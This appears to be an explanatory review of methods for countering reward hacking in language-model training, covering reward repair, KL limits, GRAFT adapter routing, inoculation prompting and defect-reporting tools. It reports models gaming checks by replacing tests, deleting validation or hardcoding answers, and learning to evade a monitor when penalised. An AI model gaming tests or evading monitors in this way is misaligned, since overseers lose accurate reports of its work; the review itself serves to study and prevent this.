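A developer who finds from hidden tests or a log of actions that a model still hacks has three broad options: repair the reward so that the hack no longer increases it, tighten the limit on training, or let the hack happen in training and contain what the model learns from it. Repair is usually the first choice if the tests identify the exploit, because it removes the incentive to hack. Tightening makes sense when the exploit survived in its original form and the limit was too loose. If the hack has changed into a form that the monitor misses, a larger penalty is unlikely to help, and containment becomes the better option.

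### Repairing the reward

For a coding task, repair can be as simple as running the tests where the model can't change them. Learned rewards are harder to fix because their flaws are harder to find. The simplest repair in *IR³* trains only on a clean reward that leaves out the features linked to hacking, so it depends on the diagnosis having found all of those features.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill learn the repair from people's comparisons. The repaired reward is

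original proxy reward + learned correction

where the correction can differ for every step the agent takes. The method trains a policy on the current reward and asks a person to compare its episodes with those of a reference policy. It then refits the correction to all the comparisons so far, and repeats.

More than one correction can fit the same comparison. In the traffic simulation described earlier, suppose the proxy gives 10 points to an episode in which the self-driving cars block an on-ramp and 6 points to an ordinary one, and the person prefers the ordinary one. The correction could raise the ordinary episode's score above 10 or lower the other's below 6. The method is biased towards lowering scores, because most hacks exploit a proxy that rewards bad behaviour too highly. It also discourages corrections to episodes that the proxy already ranked correctly. Both biases fade over successive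 rounds, in case the proxy has other kinds of errors.

The method guarantees that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. By then, the person has compared the two policies' episodes, and the repaired reward is consistent with every comparison. Because the trained policy is the best one under the repaired reward, that reward never scores the reference policy's episodes higher, so the person didn't prefer them either.

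This argument relies on the strong assumptions that the person makes no mistakes, compares every possible pair of episodes, and judges each episode by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may not judge whole episodes this way. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the policy will ever settle. Their experiments did not include a version that explores more widely, but they prove that its total shortfall from the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

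The experiments covered traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and the tomato-watering gridworld, with simulated preferences based on the true reward. Averaged over three runs, the method beat the reference policy in all four tasks and matched or beat every alternative. It did better than an alternative that kept the flawed proxy and added the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' distance penalties. A weak reference policy may explain the difference, because staying close to it rules out good policies, but comparing a hack with it can still show what is wrong with the hack.

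The repair did not always last. In the glucose task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so developers should test a repaired reward over a longer run than the one that produced it. The experiments did not include language models, and people could take a long time to compare whole coding sessions.

### When a tighter limit helps

A tighter KL limit works best against exploits that start out rare. A larger penalty helps when the monitor catches most hacks but hacking still increases the model's reward. However, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that a larger penalty can also encourage evasion.

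A penalty cannot deter a hack that the monitor never flags. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, by Ward, Hu and colleagues, demonstrates this on an arithmetic task from *Countdown-Code* (2026). For example, the model might have to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, using each number once. It returns its answer and a file that tests the answer, and earns full reward if the answer passes. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check that it used each number once, or by substituting an easier problem.

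The team's monitor detected only replaced tests. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty for flagged responses, the model stopped replacing the tests but learned to delete the check in about 26 percent of responses. The result was similar at every penalty size they tried. A developer who used proxy reward and flagged hacks to choose among the team's baseline models would have picked a penalised model that hacked 28 percent of the time.

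### Containing what the hack teaches

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which controls where in the network the model learns to hack and leaves the reward unchanged. They freeze the original model and add two adapters to every layer, a "retain" adapter for wanted behaviour and a "forget" adapter for hacks. Together, the adapters add about 0.7 percent to the size of Qwen3-8B. Both stay on while the model writes its responses.

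Responses that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, while all other responses update both adapters. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter and use the rest of the model.

GRAFT doubles the update from a flagged response because that response changes only one adapter instead of two. Otherwise, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

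GRAFT also leaves flagged responses out of the group average that GRPO uses. Suppose two flagged hacks score 1, an honest success scores 1 and an honest failure scores 0. If the average includes the hacks, it is 0.75, so the success is 0.25 above it and the failure is 0.75 below. The retain adapter would then learn mostly what to avoid. Without the hacks, the average is 0.5, and the success and the failure count equally.

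The retain adapter also has to work alone after training, so the team did some of the training with the forget adapter switched off, using programming problems without the loophole.

Before the team removed the forget adapter, the model replaced the tests in up to 38 percent of responses. Afterwards, it hacked in an average of 1.6 percent of responses over eight runs, counting every kind of hack, compared with 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning. Its honest solve rate, which started at about 60 percent, rose by 16 points according to the paper's text and 19 according to one of its tables. A removable adapter is not enough without the routing. When the team trained the same adapters but ignored the monitor, the model still hacked in about 22 percent of responses after one was removed.

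### Why undetected hacks can disappear too

An undetected hack updates both adapters, so it may survive when the forget adapter is removed. In the arithmetic task, the undetected hacks never became common, which is probably why they didn't survive there. A model that already earns full reward by replacing the tests has little to gain from deleting a check.

This can't explain every result. In some smaller experiments, the model used undetected hacks throughout training, yet removing the forget adapter still reduced them. The forget adapter may make all kinds of hacking more likely. The model would then already give undetected hacks a high probability, so training on them would change the retain adapter very little.

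Another possibility is absorption, in which updates from undetected hacks strengthen hacking features that the forget adapter already has, instead of building new ones in the retain adapter. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found suggestive evidence of this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where they used gradient routing to isolate dangerous knowledge. Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence of it.

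The forget adapter learned something broader than one trick. In another coding environment, the model with both adapters hacked about 40 percent of the time, mostly by hardcoding the answers to visible tests, which it had never done in training. Removing the forget adapter cut hacking to 9.9 percent, close to the original model's 11.5 percent. But when the team changed the prompts further, the forget adapter made almost no difference in four of five variants.

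GRAFT can fail if the monitor catches too few of the hacks. In a toy addition task, a model with 135 million parameters earned a bonus for adding words such as "indeed" and "actually". The monitor recognised "indeed", which appeared in about four-fifths of the hacks before training. When the team switched the monitor to miss "indeed" and recognise the other words, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60 percent of the time.

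It also can't help if the model stops producing honest work. In one version of a sorting task, the model tried to hack every prompt, including those where hacking earned nothing, so training had no honest answers to reinforce. Penalties did slightly better because they made honest answers worthwhile on more prompts. Across the six toy tasks, models trained with GRAFT hacked less than those trained with the alternatives but often did worse on the task itself. A fifth of the responses in the GRAFT runs were also subject to an ordinary penalty for flagged hacks, so the reduction in hacking can't be credited to GRAFT alone.

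In the largest test, the team trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, with labels for only a fifth of the hacks. When told to hack in the prompt, the model trained with GRAFT did so on none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30 percent for the untrained model. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods hacked on fewer than 5 percent of tasks, so the test doesn't show that GRAFT is better in ordinary use.

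Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their evidence comes from small models and simple monitors. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed fixed rules with known blind spots, and an LLM judge might behave differently.

### Working without labelled hacks

One researcher tried to replace the monitor with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations. The vector was the average difference in activations between hacked and clean solutions to coding problems, calculated from about 20 made-up pairs.

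A vector built from vampires and werewolves worked as well as the vector that had at first seemed good enough to decide which updates to route. The early training data included hacks from an outside source but no honest answers from it, so almost any meaningful direction could separate hacks from honest answers. In a fairer test, no vector made without labels scored above 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect classifier.

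The researcher then stopped using the routing and started two adapters in opposite directions along the vector, so that one of them might learn the hacks. The trained model hacked 52.9 percent of the time, and removing the hack adapter cut this to 19.5 percent. But when the starting directions were reversed, the final model hacked only slightly more often, at 22 percent, so much of the reduction may have come from discarding half of what the model had learned. The runs lasted only 30 steps and each evaluation used 32 prompts, so the idea needs a larger test.

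### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting needs no extra parameters. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the hack, then remove it before release. They hope the model learns to hack only when asked. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the prompts that a model normally receives. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) prints one version of the instruction, which tells the model that the run is testing environments for weaknesses and that reward hacking "is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

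In the December 2025 coding benchmark, the protection was modest and unreliable. Some models rarely hacked without the instruction, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The instruction that protected best also described the loophole, and it reduced coding performance the most. A developer who can write such an instruction already knows the loophole and may be able to fix the reward instead.

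*Countdown-Code* reports a much stronger effect. Two models that hacked nearly 100 percent of the time with the instruction almost stopped when the researchers removed it. In Ward and colleagues' version of the task, the best of several instructions reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When only half the problems had the loophole, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both hacking and honest performance. The problems without the loophole probably helped because the model could keep learning the real task from them.

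Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The company's earlier experiments tested whether the technique stops reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour, but did not measure how much the finished model still hacked. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites evidence that training with any fixed prompt provides part of the benefit, and that sentences resembling the instruction can trigger misbehaviour later, even when they mean the opposite.

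### Letting the agent report a broken task

Some hacks happen because the task is faulty. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight leading models nine programming problems whose checkers rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. In some conditions, the models had a tool for reporting the fault, a written policy against hacking, or both. Each condition had 360 runs.

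| Condition | Runs with hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One-sentence instruction not to hack | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and the share of problems solved did not change significantly. The remaining hacks all came from two Gemini models. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more with only the tool or only the policy than with neither.

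The tool therefore reduced hacking, but it is less clear how much of the reduction came from agents reporting instead of hacking. Only two of the 154 reports came from runs that also involved hacking, but some of the agents that filed reports might not have hacked even without the tool, and the policy alone achieved most of the total reduction. The prompts that introduced the tool also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the tool's effect includes the effect of that advice.

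The reports also help repair rewards, since 153 of the 154 correctly named the fault. In the runs with the tool, monitoring the agents' reasoning and code comments identified the fault 38.2 percent of the time, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3 percent.

Gomez tested finished models and did no further training. Reinforcement learning would favor a hack that passed the tests over a report that the task was broken, if the report received no reward. Developers would need to check these reports and reward only the valid ones, or the model could learn to report every difficult task as broken.

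### Choosing for one failed run

In the run where Qwen3-8B learned to delete a check, the monitor flags nothing, but a held-out copy of the original test shows that about 26 percent of responses still cheat. The developer has at least five options.

| Option | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Grade only the answer, using the original test and numbers | Removes the reward for all three known hacks |
| Increase the penalty | Similar hacking at every penalty size tried |
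| Limit KL to 0.1 nats | By calculation, keeps deleted checks below about 10% of responses |
| Train with GRAFT | 1.6% hacking over eight runs |
| Use inoculation prompting | Reduced hacking, and matched GRAFT when half the problems were safe |

Repairing the grader is the best choice here because the exploit is known, the repair takes little work, and it doesn't depend on the monitor. The developer should restart from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so that the new run doesn't begin with a model that has already learned the hack.

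A KL limit is a reasonable second safeguard, although the team did not test one in this task. The original model deleted the check in 1.6 percent of its responses, and reaching 26 percent takes at least 0.51 nats of KL divergence. Raising the honest solve rate from 60 to 79 percent takes at least 0.08 nats, so a limit of 0.1 nats could leave room for it. However, changes in the model's writing style would also count toward the limit, so it might block part of the improvement.

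If the developer couldn't repair the grader, GRAFT would be the best-supported remaining option. Inoculation prompting would be easier to try first if many of the problems were known to be safe. A reporting tool has less support here because Gomez tested checkers that reject good answers, while this grader accepts bad ones.

After the repair, the original test is part of the reward, so it is no longer an independent check. The developer needs a new check, such as reading a random sample of the answers that pass.
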